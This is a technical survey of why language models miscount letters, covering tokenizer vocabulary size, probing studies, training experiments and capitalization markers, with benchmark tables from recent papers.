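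*SyntaxBench* avoids the objection by comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths. The random strings average 1.9 characters per token and the English words 3.2, so the letters in the random strings are more exposed without anything being inserted. Of 197 comparisons across six tasks, 172 showed no significant difference. Random strings were easier in 23 and English words in two. When token length makes a difference, shorter tokens seem to help.

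In one of its tests, which asked for a word's length, accuracy without reasoning fell from 97.7 percent for one-token words to 46.2 percent for words of six tokens or more. This is weaker evidence of a tokenizer effect than it looks, because words with that many tokens are also long, and the length of a long word is harder to get right however the tokenizer splits it.

### Tallying with every item in view

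Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested counting without the spelling problem. They gave 205 models a row of identical items with a separator between them, such as a's and commas, and asked how many items there were. They lengthened the row step by step and recorded the length up to which each model gave the exact number more often than not. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a frontier model of 2026, reached 317. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to the limit, then collapsed within a narrow range of lengths.

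No English word contains even ten r's, so a limit on how high models can count can't explain the strawberry error in any model near that median. But in a word, the r's are mixed with other letters. When Dai and Fan mixed the target item with distractors, six open-weight models answering immediately were right only 10 to 48 percent of the time, though they easily handled the same counts in a row of identical items. Picking out the items to count is evidently harder than counting them, even when every item is visible to the model.

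Dai and Fan ran 77 models with written reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the median model used 224 times as many output tokens, but the median change in the counting limit was zero. Their explanation is that notes help only if the model can tie each one to a place in the input. In a row of identical a's, a note reading "27 so far" doesn't identify which a was the 27th. The letters of "strawberry" are mostly different and come in a known order, so the model can match each written count to its place. This would also explain GPT-4o mini's trouble with long solid strings of a's and b's.

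Some small models may represent the right count internally and still give the wrong one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters letter-counting questions whose answers were one, two or three, and took the most probable next token as the model's answer. The models scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" nearly every time. Probes could still recover the letter count from the early and middle layers, and Datta and colleagues traced the failure to components in the last layers that lowered the probability of the right answer.

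Word length may have inflated those probes' results. Acharya and colleagues also sampled words evenly by count at first, and found that word length then predicted the count, because words that contain a letter three times tend to be long. With that shortcut in the data, probes beat simple predictors in only 2 of 16 models. After the team matched the words for length and repeated letters, and chose the letters to ask about more evenly, probes beat the predictors in 14 of 16 models when the prompt included three examples. So the models do seem to contain some information about the count, though the probes' best margin over the predictors was only 26 points.

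### Training a model to count

Fine-tuning a model on letter counting is another way to separate the two causes, because it changes the model but not the tokenizer. If practice on some words improves the model's counting in others, it must have some access to the letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) examines whether this happens with ChatGPT. More general training does not seem to be enough, since Datta and colleagues found the same failures in models before and after they were trained to follow instructions.

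### How often current models still fail

By late 2025 the original "strawberry" question was no longer a useful test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports that in November 2025 the leading chatbots answered it correctly when asked directly but made mistakes on variants, including a misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r. Its appendix also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question. The evidence is a few hand-picked screenshots, so it gives no failure rate.

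The most recent counting scores for commercial models come from the appendix of a study of how AI shopping agents respond to nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used letter counting to check that the reasoning setting made a difference. They asked six models five questions without tools, each 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it on high. One question asked for the number of r's in "raspberry" and another for the number of w's, of which there are none. The other three used invented words that no model could have memorised: the w's in "waspbewwy" (3), the s in "laspbelly" (1) and the b's in "baspbebbby" (5).

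| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Spelled the word out in its answer, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 100 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.6 | 96.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6 | 100 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0 | 100 | 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All six | 80.3 | 99.3 | 59.4 |

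(Percent of 500 answers per model and setting.)

With reasoning on, the models failed 20 times in 3,000. All 20 failures came from GPT-5.4 mini, 19 of them on "waspbewwy". With reasoning off, the models failed about one time in five, and the failures clustered. GPT-5.4 counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly 95 times out of 100 but never counted the w's in "waspbewwy" correctly, which suggests that it got the familiar word right partly from memory.

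The last column matters as much as the scores. Both Claude models scored perfectly with reasoning off, but they nearly always spelled the word out in the reply, so they were still counting in writing. The two OpenAI models replied in a short sentence and, as a pair, gained more from turning reasoning on than the Google or Claude pair did. Differences between companies' scores with reasoning off therefore largely reflect how readily their models spell words out.

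The study tested only five words, so it gives no failure rate for English words in general. Repeating a question a hundred times measures how consistently a model answers it, but doesn't show how the model would do on other words. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the scores don't describe the newest models either.

A model can spell a word out correctly and still miscount its letters. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a widely shared video in which ChatGPT's voice mode counts three e's in "seventeen". It spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, but still insisted on three when the user pointed out the fourth. Landymore reports that an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one. Users can therefore get a much weaker model than the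 company's best.

Tasks that need long or exact bookkeeping remain hard even with reasoning. *SyntaxBench* tested open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters in October 2026. In one task, models had to return the characters between two numbered positions in a text of 200 to 500 words, and the best model got 6.75 percent right. On edit distance, GPT-OSS-20B scored 89 percent and no other model scored above 43 percent. Reasoning sometimes lowered scores. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2 percent of the time with reasoning off and 88.6 percent with it on.

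A model that counts letters by running code only has to copy the string into the program correctly. Halimeh and colleagues didn't let models run code, so their figures don't show how much it would help. Copying should be easy for a single word, but it becomes the weak point for very long strings. Dai and Fan had two models copy rows of identical items into a tool call, and both copied exactly up to a few hundred items but made mistakes beyond that.

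## What vocabulary size does to spelling

The builder of a BPE tokenizer sets the size of the vocabulary, and that number largely determines how finely the tokenizer cuts a word. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, built tokenizers of five sizes and show how each one treats the British word "jumper" in mid-sentence:

| Vocabulary size | Tokens for "␣jumper" |
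|---|---|
| 500 | ␣j + um + p + er |
| 4,000 | ␣j + um + per |
| 32,000 | ␣j + umper |
| 64,000 | ␣jumper |
| 128,000 | ␣jumper |

A common argument is that the small vocabularies in this table make letter tasks harder. To count the e's in "jumper", a model with a 64,000-entry vocabulary needs only the fact that the token "␣jumper" contains one e. A model with a 500-entry vocabulary needs a count for each of four tokens and must then add 0 + 0 + 0 + 1, with a chance of error at each step. Spelling information in the training text is also easier to attach to one token than to a sequence of four, and a small vocabulary has single tokens only for the most common words.

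The same table also supports the opposite argument, that a smaller vocabulary makes spelling easier. With 500 entries, the p in "jumper" is its own token, so the model needs to learn very little to find it, and the token "er" has only two letters. The model also has 500 spellings to learn instead of 128,000, and each token appears more often in the training data.

Vocabulary size affects how ordinary text is split into tokens less than the "jumper" example suggests. In *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu (2026) trained BPE tokenizers on 500 megabytes of English educational web pages. The average token covered 4.00 characters with 8,192 entries and 5.19 with 262,144, so a vocabulary 32 times as large made tokens only 30 percent longer. Increasing the vocabulary to a million entries lengthened tokens by less than 1 percent more. Most running text consists of common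 words, which are single tokens even in a small vocabulary.

In the vocabulary of about 50,000 entries that Sato and Sasano used, 42.7 percent of the entries made of letters had seven or more letters, and only 10.9 percent had three or fewer. A larger vocabulary therefore mainly affects less common words, by turning several short tokens into one long one.

Sato and Sasano's probe detected letters least reliably in long tokens. Among BPE tokens of up to three letters, it scored 86.2 percent on those from inside a word and 75.3 percent on those that begin one. A smaller vocabulary produces more short tokens and more tokens inside words, and both should make letters easier to learn. However, the probe only tested whether a letter was present, not whether a model can add up letters across tokens.

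### How often a model meets its rarest token

The claim that each token appears more often can be worked out roughly from Zipf's law, a regularity in the word counts of natural languages. It says that frequency falls in proportion to rank: the second most common word appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. If tokens follow the same law, a text of N tokens drawn from a vocabulary of V entries contains the token of rank r about

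N / (r × H) times, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/V.

Dividing by H makes the counts add up to N. For large V, H is close to the natural logarithm of V plus 0.577. The rarest token has rank V, which gives:

| | 15,000 entries | 200,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| H | 10.19 | 12.78 |
| Share of the text taken by the rarest token | 1 in 153,000 | 1 in 2,557,000 |
| Appearances in 13 billion tokens | 85,000 | 5,100 |

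Under Zipf's law, the rarest token in a 15,000-token vocabulary appears about 17 times as often as the rarest in a 200,000-token vocabulary. Most of the difference comes from rank (200,000 / 15,000 = 13.3). The rest comes from the harmonic number H, which is lower for the smaller vocabulary, so the token at any given rank gets a larger share of the text (12.78 / 10.19 = 1.25).

The calculation assumes that both texts contain the same number of tokens. If they contain the same words instead, the small vocabulary produces more tokens. According to Mittal and colleagues' figures, the difference is at most 30 percent, so the ratio would be between 17 and 22.

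It also assumes that Zipf's law holds for the whole list, which is much less certain. In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) plotted token frequency against rank for six published tokenizers and found similar curves for all six on English news text. But they measured the law's fit on only about the 400 most frequent tokens, reasoning that such laws tend to hold only above some minimum frequency. The calculation here uses ranks 15,000 and 200,000. If real frequencies drop faster than the law predicts towards the end of the list, the gap is wider than 17.

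The gain is also limited to the rarest tokens, because the small vocabulary has no very rare ones. At any given rank, its token appears only 1.25 times as often as the large vocabulary's, so a common token like "␣the" gains little.

More appearances don't necessarily teach spelling, because reading "␣strawberry" in another thousand recipes doesn't reveal its letters. Lotz and colleagues cite a recommendation that each rare token should appear at least 100 times in training for a model to learn how it is used. On the figures above, even the rarest of 200,000 tokens appears far more often than that. Learning to spell a token may take far more appearances, but the evidence is mixed. Sato and Sasano's model improved with training, from 61.4 percent at the first of five checkpoints to 66.7 percent at the last. But they also cite earlier findings that letters are easier to extract from rare tokens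 than from frequent ones, the opposite of what we would expect if more appearances taught spelling.

### An artificial language with an adjustable vocabulary

*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți et al., 2025) varied the vocabulary and held the rest of the training fixed, using an artificial language without grammar or meaning. Each vocabulary had between 256 and 32,768 tokens, made up of single letters, digits, a space, and made-up words. The words were random strings of one fixed length, either four, six or eight letters. Each sentence consisted of 16 words drawn uniformly at random. Each word was one token, but if a task damaged a word, the tokenizer split what remained into single letters.

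The models trained on 19 tasks at once, seven involving whole words and twelve involving letters. Cosma and colleagues illustrate the tasks with the sentence "Strawberries are red and sweet."

| Task | Output |
|---|---|
| Remove the word "red" | Strawberries are and sweet. |
| Remove the letter r | Stawbeies ae ed and sweet. |
| Keep every third letter | Saei eea e. |
| Reverse each word | seirrebwartS era der dna .teews |

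Several tasks also run in the opposite direction, where the model receives reversed letters and has to produce the original words. Despite the title, none of the tasks involves counting. No example states a word's spelling outright, but each shows some letters of some words, and the model has to piece the spellings together from many examples.

The basic model had eight layers and 10 million parameters, not counting its embeddings, and trained for 750,000 steps. A program generated new examples throughout training, so the model could not succeed by memorising answers. An answer counted only if it was entirely correct.

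Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. Cosma and colleagues recorded the onset, meaning the training step at which accuracy first passed 0.5 percent. The larger the vocabulary, the later the onset, and longer words delayed it as well. The whole-word tasks showed the same delay in a milder form. Runs with four-letter words and three sizes of model give an idea of the scale:

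| Model parameters | Vocabulary | Onset, ordinary model | Onset, with character module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8,192 | not within 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 10 million | 16,384 | not within 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 8,192 | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 45 million | 16,384 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 8,192 | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 150 million | 16,384 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

(Training steps until letter skills appear. The last column refers to an addition described below.)

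This runs against the claim that small vocabularies hurt letter tasks. In a controlled comparison, models with smaller vocabularies learned to handle letters sooner.

Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring. Reversing each of 16 four-letter words means getting 64 letters right. If a model gets each letter right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it produces a perfect answer about once in 850 attempts, but at 99 percent it does so more than half the time. Steady improvement on individual letters can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the shape of the curves, and cite earlier work in which the turning points agreed with those of less strict measures. The scoring can't explain why models with larger vocabularies lag, since every model has to get the same number of letters right.

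### Why the delay grows with the square root

Cosma and colleagues explain the delay with percolation theory, which describes how a network joins up as random links are added. Another group had already applied the theory to language models learning which properties belong to which concepts. For spelling, the tokens are the concepts and their letters are the properties. A link between a token and a letter means the model has learned that the token contains that letter.

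Early in training, the model has a few scattered links, each useful only for its own token. More examples add more links, and small clusters form. Past a certain number of links, the clusters quickly merge into one that spans most of the network. Cosma and colleagues equate this threshold with the point at which the model stops relying on isolated facts and begins to generalise.

The threshold follows from treating V tokens and K properties as a random network in which each token is linked to each property with probability p. Each property is then linked to pV tokens on average, and each token to pK properties. A cluster of linked tokens and properties keeps growing if moving from one property to its tokens, and from those to their properties, reaches more than one new property on average. This requires pV × pK to exceed 1, so the threshold is p = 1/√(VK), at which point there are VK × p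 = √(VK) links. If the model acquires links at a steady rate, the onset should come at a training step proportional to √(VK).

Cosma and colleagues set K to the number of letters in a token and divided the training steps by √(VK), where V is the vocabulary size. The onsets for different vocabularies then coincided. This scaling predicts that doubling the vocabulary delays the onset by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Their separate runs with larger models roughly agree, with measured factors of 1.44 for the model with 45 million parameters and 1.36 for the one with 150 million.

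All words in this language are equally likely, so doubling the vocabulary halves the number of times each word appears. If a model had to see every word a fixed number of times to learn its spelling, the onset would come twice as late. It came only about 1.4 times as late, so part of what the model learns from one word must carry over to others.

The theory fits the timing better than it fits the details. K in the formula is the number of available properties, which here are the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, regardless of word length. Using token length as K is an analogy. Another mechanism could also produce a delay that grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so the match between the curves doesn't establish what happens inside the model.

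Taken at face value, the formula predicts that letter skills would appear about 3.7 times later with 200,000 entries than with 15,000, because the square root of 200,000/15,000 is about 3.65. Nobody has tested this at that scale. The formula predicts only a delay, so a large model that trains for long enough may still learn the spellings, as PaLM did with 99 percent accuracy on English words.

### Giving the model the letters

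To remove the delay, Cosma and colleagues added a small second network, a character module that reads the letters. It has a single layer and about a million parameters, compared with 10 million in the main model. When the main model processes a token, the character module supplies the letters of that token and all earlier ones, with their positions. It leaves out the letters of later tokens, which would give away the answer. The main model uses this information through attention and still reads and writes ordinary tokens, so its output doesn't get longer.

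With the module, the 10-million-parameter model learned letter tasks after 77,000 steps at a vocabulary of 8,192. The ordinary model needed 15 times as many parameters to learn them about as quickly. Shrinking the module to an eighth of the main model's width made little difference. The module worked best when it fed in the letters at a single point in the middle of the main model, rather than at the beginning or the end.

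Cosma and colleagues conclude that the module makes the onset effectively independent of vocabulary size. Their main runs support this, but the runs in the table above are less consistent. With the module, doubling the vocabulary delayed the onset from 77,000 to 110,000 steps in the smallest model and from 20,000 to 45,000 in the largest, but made no difference in the middle-sized one. All of these onsets are still much earlier than without the module. If a model learns its letters this way, developers no longer have to consider spelling when they choose a vocabulary size. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, which puts spelling into the embeddings themselves, also ends by suggesting that developers revisit established vocabulary sizes.

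It is harder to say how far the main result applies to real tokenizers. A smaller vocabulary gives the artificial language fewer words, whereas in English it splits the same words into more pieces. The experiment therefore tests the advantages of having fewer spellings to learn and seeing each token more often, but not the supposed disadvantage of having to combine letters across the pieces of a word. Real tokens also vary in length and frequency.

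Cosma and colleagues repeated the experiment on five million Wikipedia sentences, using the tokenizers of GPT-2 (about 50,000 entries) and Llama 2 (32,000). With both tokenizers, the ordinary model failed to learn the letter tasks and the model with the module learned them. This is good evidence for the module, but the results can't be used to compare vocabulary sizes because the ordinary model failed both times.

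### Looking for a test on real words

Apparently no published experiment compares how well otherwise identical models trained with different vocabulary sizes count letters in real words. There is a plausible mechanism by which small vocabularies could hurt letter counting, but no direct evidence that they do.

Amber, which had the smallest vocabulary of the four models that Hiraoka and Inui tested, spelled poorly. This result doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary size, because the models came from different developers and differed in many other ways. The test also used only single-token words, so it didn't measure how well the models combine letters across tokens.

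The other result counts against the claim. If adding letters across pieces were a serious source of error, models should do worse on words with more tokens, but Uzan and Pinter found almost no such relation for counting. However, their models all had fairly large vocabularies, which rarely split a ten-letter English word into more than three or four pieces, so a vocabulary of 500 would be a harsher test.

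Wegmann and colleagues tested vocabularies as small as 500 tokens, but on other tasks. For each vocabulary size, they trained a BERT model with 110 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned it on several kinds of classification. Some tasks depended on meaning, such as judging whether two questions ask the same thing, and the researchers ran these on both clean text and text with simulated typing errors. Others depended on form, such as naming the kinds of mistakes that learners of English had made in a sentence (for example, a wrong verb tense or a missing article).

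| Vocabulary size | Meaning, clean text | Meaning, text with typos | Naming learners' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 14.1 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 15.2 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 21.7 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 23.6 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 22.8 |

(Higher is better. The first two columns give average accuracy on four tasks; the last is an F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms.)

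On misspelled text, the smallest vocabulary performed best, and every increase in size made results worse. A typo in a word that is normally a single token splits it into an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, whereas a word already split into short tokens keeps most of them when a letter is swapped. This is the closest that smaller vocabularies come to helping with letters in real text, although the task is to understand words despite their misspellings, not to report how they are spelled.

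The last column shows the opposite. The 500-entry model was worst at naming learners' errors and worst or near worst on most of the other tasks. Wegmann and colleagues suggest that BERT struggles to combine many small pieces into words and to handle the longer sequences that result. This is close to the mechanism behind the popular claim, but the models had to combine pieces into words rather than count letters.

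The training set-up may have put the small vocabularies at a disadvantage. Every model trained on 750 million tokens, so the model with a 500-entry vocabulary, which needs more tokens for the same text, read fewer words. Fine-tuning also cut off inputs at 128 tokens in most tasks, which leaves less text when the tokens are short. The choice of pre-tokenisation rule mattered more than vocabulary size. Removing the rule lowered accuracy on clean text to 73.4, lower than with any vocabulary in the table.

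### What vocabulary size does to other abilities

Vocabulary size hardly matters for English between 32,000 and 256,000 entries, the range of the six tokenizers that Lotz and colleagues compared. They trained a model of about 350 million parameters and one of about 2.7 billion with each tokenizer, on English web text. No tokenizer was consistently ahead at both model sizes on English multiple-choice tests and summaries.

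Translation quality showed clear and lasting differences between tokenizers, but it didn't consistently rise or fall with vocabulary size. The tokenizer of Aya 23, a multilingual model, has 256,000 entries and produced the best translations at both model sizes. The small model that used it did as well as a larger model using GPT-NeoX's 50,000-entry tokenizer. However, the second-best tokenizer overall was the smallest, Phi-3-mini's, which has 32,000 entries and beat tokenizers with 50,000, 65,000 and 100,000. How well the entries fit the languages involved evidently matters more than how many there are.

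*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports the same for Arabic. Raising the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 entries considerably reduced the number of tokens, but the model trained with the larger vocabulary did not necessarily do better on downstream tasks.

These comparisons show that a developer can vary vocabulary size widely without much effect on general ability in English, though none of them measured spelling. Developers can therefore choose a size for other reasons, and in practice they choose it based on cost.

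### Why vocabularies have grown

A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens but requires more computation for each one, because the model chooses its next token by scoring every entry in the vocabulary, using a table with one row per entry. In Mittal and colleagues' small models, going from 8,192 to 262,144 entries cut training speed from about 198,000 tokens per second to 83,000. Training took the least computation with 16,384 entries.

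Once the model is in use, the best vocabulary size depends on how many users each chip serves. A chip that serves a single user must read the whole scoring table to produce one token, so a small vocabulary leaves less to read. A data centre that serves many users at once reads the table once for all of them. Mittal and colleagues recommend about 32,000 entries for a model that runs on a user's own device and 131,000 to 262,000 for a data centre. Published vocabularies have also grown, from 32,000 in Llama 2 to more than 100,000 in GPT-4 and 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2.

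Tao and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the best vocabulary size for model quality grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Mittal and colleagues use a version of this rule that gives about 63,000 entries for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Extending it to larger models gives about 136,000 entries for 7 billion parameters and about 430,000 for 70 billion.

Mittal and colleagues interpret their results as agreeing with the square-root rule, but the results are weak evidence for it. They measured quality in bits per byte, which shows how well a model predicts text regardless of its tokenizer; lower is better. At around 100 million parameters, all six vocabularies from 8,192 to 262,144 came within 2 percent of one another, with 16,384 slightly ahead. At 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, they compared only three vocabulary sizes, and the scores differed by less than 1 percent: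 1.387 for 65,536 entries, 1.397 for 262,144 and 1.399 for 16,384. The model with the largest vocabulary also used nearly half its parameters for the tables that read and score tokens.

Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They wanted to separate the effects of token length from the effects of a large table. In one method, they disabled 75 or 90 percent of the 128,000 entries in Llama 3's tokenizer, which forced it to use shorter tokens, but kept the model's tables at full size. Disabling 90 percent left about 12,800 entries and shortened the average English token from 4.57 bytes to 3.71.

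| Training computation (operations) | 90% disabled | 75% disabled | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0819 | 1.0709 | 1.0635 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.9554 | 0.9502 | 0.9461 |
| 10²¹ | 0.8665 | 0.8658 | 0.8659 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.8466 | 0.8469 | 0.8479 |

(Bits per byte; lower is better.)

With little training, the full vocabulary was clearly best. Its lead shrank as training increased, and in the largest runs smaller vocabularies did better. The final difference is tiny, as Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on the trend across 988 models of another type, which read bytes and group them into segments of adjustable length, and 320 models with ordinary tokens. In both groups, the best token length fell slowly as training computation rose. They attribute this to shorter tokens giving the model more steps, and so more computation, for the same stretch of text.

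Limisiewicz and colleagues trace their disagreement with Tao and colleagues partly to the resources that the tables use. Tao and colleagues changed token length by changing the vocabulary size, so the tables for a large vocabulary took up a large share of a small model's resources. That share shrank as models grew, so the best vocabulary size rose. Tao and colleagues also tested each model on a fixed number of tokens, while Limisiewicz and colleagues used a fixed number of bytes. Text becomes easier to predict the more of it the model has already read, so a fixed number of tokens favours tokenizers with longer tokens.

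If the trend continues at the much larger budgets of commercial models, shorter tokens would be easier to spell and slightly better for predicting text. They would still require more computation to run, because the same English text takes 23 percent more tokens with 90 percent of the vocabulary disabled.

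## Separate markers for capital letters and word boundaries

A vocabulary built from ordinary text contains many of its words several times. Because most tokenizers make the leading space part of the token, "the" with a space and "the" without one can each have an entry. Capitals multiply the entries again. A common word can end up with six:

| | With a space in front | Without a space |
|---|---|---|
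| Lower case | ␣the | the |
| First letter capital | ␣The | The |
| All capitals | ␣THE | THE |

Land and Meister (2026) checked the 10,000 most frequent English words against cl100k, the OpenAI tokenizer with about 100,000 entries that GPT-4 uses. cl100k has single tokens for 3,784 of them, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 have tokens for all six forms. The phrase "to be or not to be" contains two different tokens for "to" because only the second "to" has a space before it.

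The vocabulary does not link these entries. Each has its own embedding, so the rarer form of a common word can get as little training as a rare string. Two forms of a word may also be split differently. cl100k has one token for "together" after a space, but splits the word into "to" + "gether" when there is no space before it. Land and Meister found 5,178 words that are a single token in one form and several tokens in the other.

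Capitals can break a word up much further. Powalski and Stanisławek (2020), in *UniCase*, give an example from the tokenizer of RoBERTa:

| Word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| acknowledgement | ␣acknowledgement |
| Acknowledgement | ␣A + cknowled + gement |
| ACKNOWLEDGEMENT | ␣AC + KN + OW + LED + G + EMENT |

When a vocabulary has separate tokens for forms of a word that differ only in capitalization or word boundaries, a model has to learn the same spelling repeatedly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes a word whose variants involve 22 distinct tokens, all of which the model has to connect with one spelling. A tokenizer can avoid some of this repetition by encoding capitals and word boundaries as their own tokens, so that the different forms share one lower-case entry.

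### Throwing the capitals away

The simplest way to merge the forms is to lowercase all text first, as BERT's tokenizer does. This discards the capitals, so a model trained this way cannot write a capital letter or count the capitals in "WiFi".

It also loses a signal that models respond to. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only the letter case in the inputs of 13 models (nine text models, including two reasoning models, and four that also took images). The researchers used each benchmark's answer key to find the part of the text that held the answer, wrote that part in capitals or in alternating case ("wRoNg"), and measured how much attention the model gave it and how often the model answered correctly.

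In Qwen2.5 7B, capitals raised the attention on the answer by about 2 percentage points, and alternating case raised it by up to 2.8. Capitals improved accuracy by 1.85 points when the rest of the text was in lower case, but alternating case lowered it by up to 2.9. Accuracy changed more in other models, with Llama 3.1 8B losing as much as 14 points with alternating case. In the two reasoning models, accuracy typically changed by less than half a point. In the models that take images, unusual case in the prompt mostly shifted attention from the image to the text.

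Capitals helped partly because the researchers capitalised the answer itself, which gave the model a hint. Alternating case may have hurt because the tokenizer has to break "wRoNg" into short, unfamiliar pieces. Dillitzer and colleagues argue that the effect is not a tokenizer artefact because it appeared with three different families of tokenizer. But none of those tokenizers uses case markers, so the study can't show how a model with them would respond.

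Another risk of lower-casing is that the step can be lost when the model is converted to another format. In *Manacá-1B*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained a Brazilian Portuguese model of 1.72 billion parameters with a tokenizer that lower-cased everything. When they converted the model to Hugging Face's format to run standard tests, the conversion dropped the lower-casing step without a warning. The tokenizer had no entries for capital letters, so it encoded them as raw bytes, using tokens that had never occurred in the model's training.

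The converted tokenizer's output did not match the original's on any of five Portuguese test strings. On LAMBADA-PT, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, Manacá-1B scored 25.0 percent, slightly below a model with a tenth as many parameters. After Menezes and colleagues put the missing step back, Manacá-1B scored 45.3 percent with the same weights, the best result of any model in their comparison with fewer than 7 billion parameters. This shows how much an unfamiliar tokenization of capitals can hurt a model's performance, although LAMBADA-PT is not a letter task.

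### Markers that keep the capitals

A case marker keeps the shared lower-case entry and records the capital separately, so the original text is recoverable. The idea became popular in machine translation. Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, were translating Reddit comments, where people use capitals for shouting. Their systems treated "TASTY" and "tasty" as unrelated words. They lower-cased the text, split it into tokens, and added a marker after each token that had contained capitals, a method they called inline casing. With ↑ for "first letter capital" and ⇑ for "all capitals", their example comes out like this:

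They were SO TASTY!! → they / ↑ / were / so / ⇑ / tas / ⇑ / ty / ⇑ / !!

Mixed-case words don't fit either marker, so Bérard and colleagues split them where the case changes. For example, "MacDonalds" becomes mac / ↑ / donalds / ↑.

Etchegoyhen and Gete Ugarte (2020), in *To Case or not to case*, compared inline casing with other ways of handling capitals on the same data. They put the marker before the word instead of after each piece, and inserted it before running BPE. On German news translated into English, inline casing scored 34.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, against 33.9 for text left in its natural case and 32.6 for lower-casing everything and restoring capitals afterwards. On headlines, where English capitalises most words, the scores were 20.6, 18.9 and 11.9, in the same order. Inline casing was the best method overall, but the gains on ordinary text were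 small, and there was no gain on news translated from English into Turkish.

The main drawback of separate markers is that they make the token sequence longer, because each marker is a token. *Perplexity-Driven Case Encoding Needs Augmentation for CAPITALIZATION Robustness* (Jain, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2023) shows how different schemes encode "This IS a SHORT PHRASE ABOUT a PhD."

| Scheme | Tokens | Count |
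|---|---|---|
| No markers | This / IS / a / S / HO / RT / ␣ / PH / RA / SE / A / BO / UT / a / PhD / . | 16 |
| Marker after each piece (2019) | this / ↑ / is / ⇑ / a / short / ⇑ / phrase / ⇑ / about / ⇑ / a / ph / ↑ / d / ↑ / . | 17 |
| Marker before each word (2020) | ↑ / this / ⇑ / is / a / ⇑ / short / ⇑ / phrase / ⇑ / about / a / ↑ / ph / ~ / ⇑ / d / . | 18 |
| Marker that can merge with the word (2023) | ↑this / ⇑ / is / a / ⇑⇑ / short / phrase / ␣ / about / ⇓ / a / ↑ph / ↑d / . | 14 |

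(Spaces attached to words are left out. The mark ~ joins the parts of a mixed-case word; ⇑⇑ opens a run of three or more words in capitals and ⇓ closes it.)

In their 2023 scheme, Jain and colleagues attach the capitalisation marker to the word before the tokenizer learns its vocabulary. The learning algorithm then either merges the two into one entry or keeps them separate. "This" is often capitalised, so "↑this" became one entry, while the marker for "IS" stayed separate because the word is rarely written in capitals. A run of capitalised words needs only one marker at each end.

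They then trained English-to-German translation models with each scheme. They also tried augmenting the training data by converting small fractions of it to capitals, lower case or title case.

| Scheme | Extra altered text | Quality, ordinary text | Quality, all capitals | Output length, ordinary text | Output length, all capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | no | 66.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 43.7 |
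| No markers | yes | 66.3 | 60.9 | 24.6 | 48.3 |
| Marker after each piece | no | 64.9 | 56.9 | 29.7 | 42.5 |
| Marker after each piece | yes | 65.1 | 66.6 | 29.4 | 44.1 |
| Marker that can merge | no | 66.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| Marker that can merge | yes | 66.3 | 66.0 | 25.4 | 26.9 |

(Quality is ChrF, which measures overlap in characters with a human translation; higher is better. Length is in tokens per sentence.)

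With the mergeable marker, "SHORT PHRASE" used the same lower-case tokens as "short phrase", yet the model translated text in capitals exactly as badly as a model without markers. It improved only after training on more capitalised text. Sharing tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that a skill learned on lower-case words carries over to words in capitals, and any claim that markers would help with spelling has to account for this. The older scheme, which put a marker after each piece, transferred better without extra training text, but its output was longer and translation was slower.

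Powalski and Stanisławek avoided the extra tokens by changing the model. Their model, UniCase, adds a small "case embedding" for lower, title or upper case to the embedding of the lower-case word. On English comprehension tests rewritten in capitals, UniCase scored 83.1, compared with 83.3 on the original text. A RoBERTa model they trained for comparison fell from 82.9 to 77.2.

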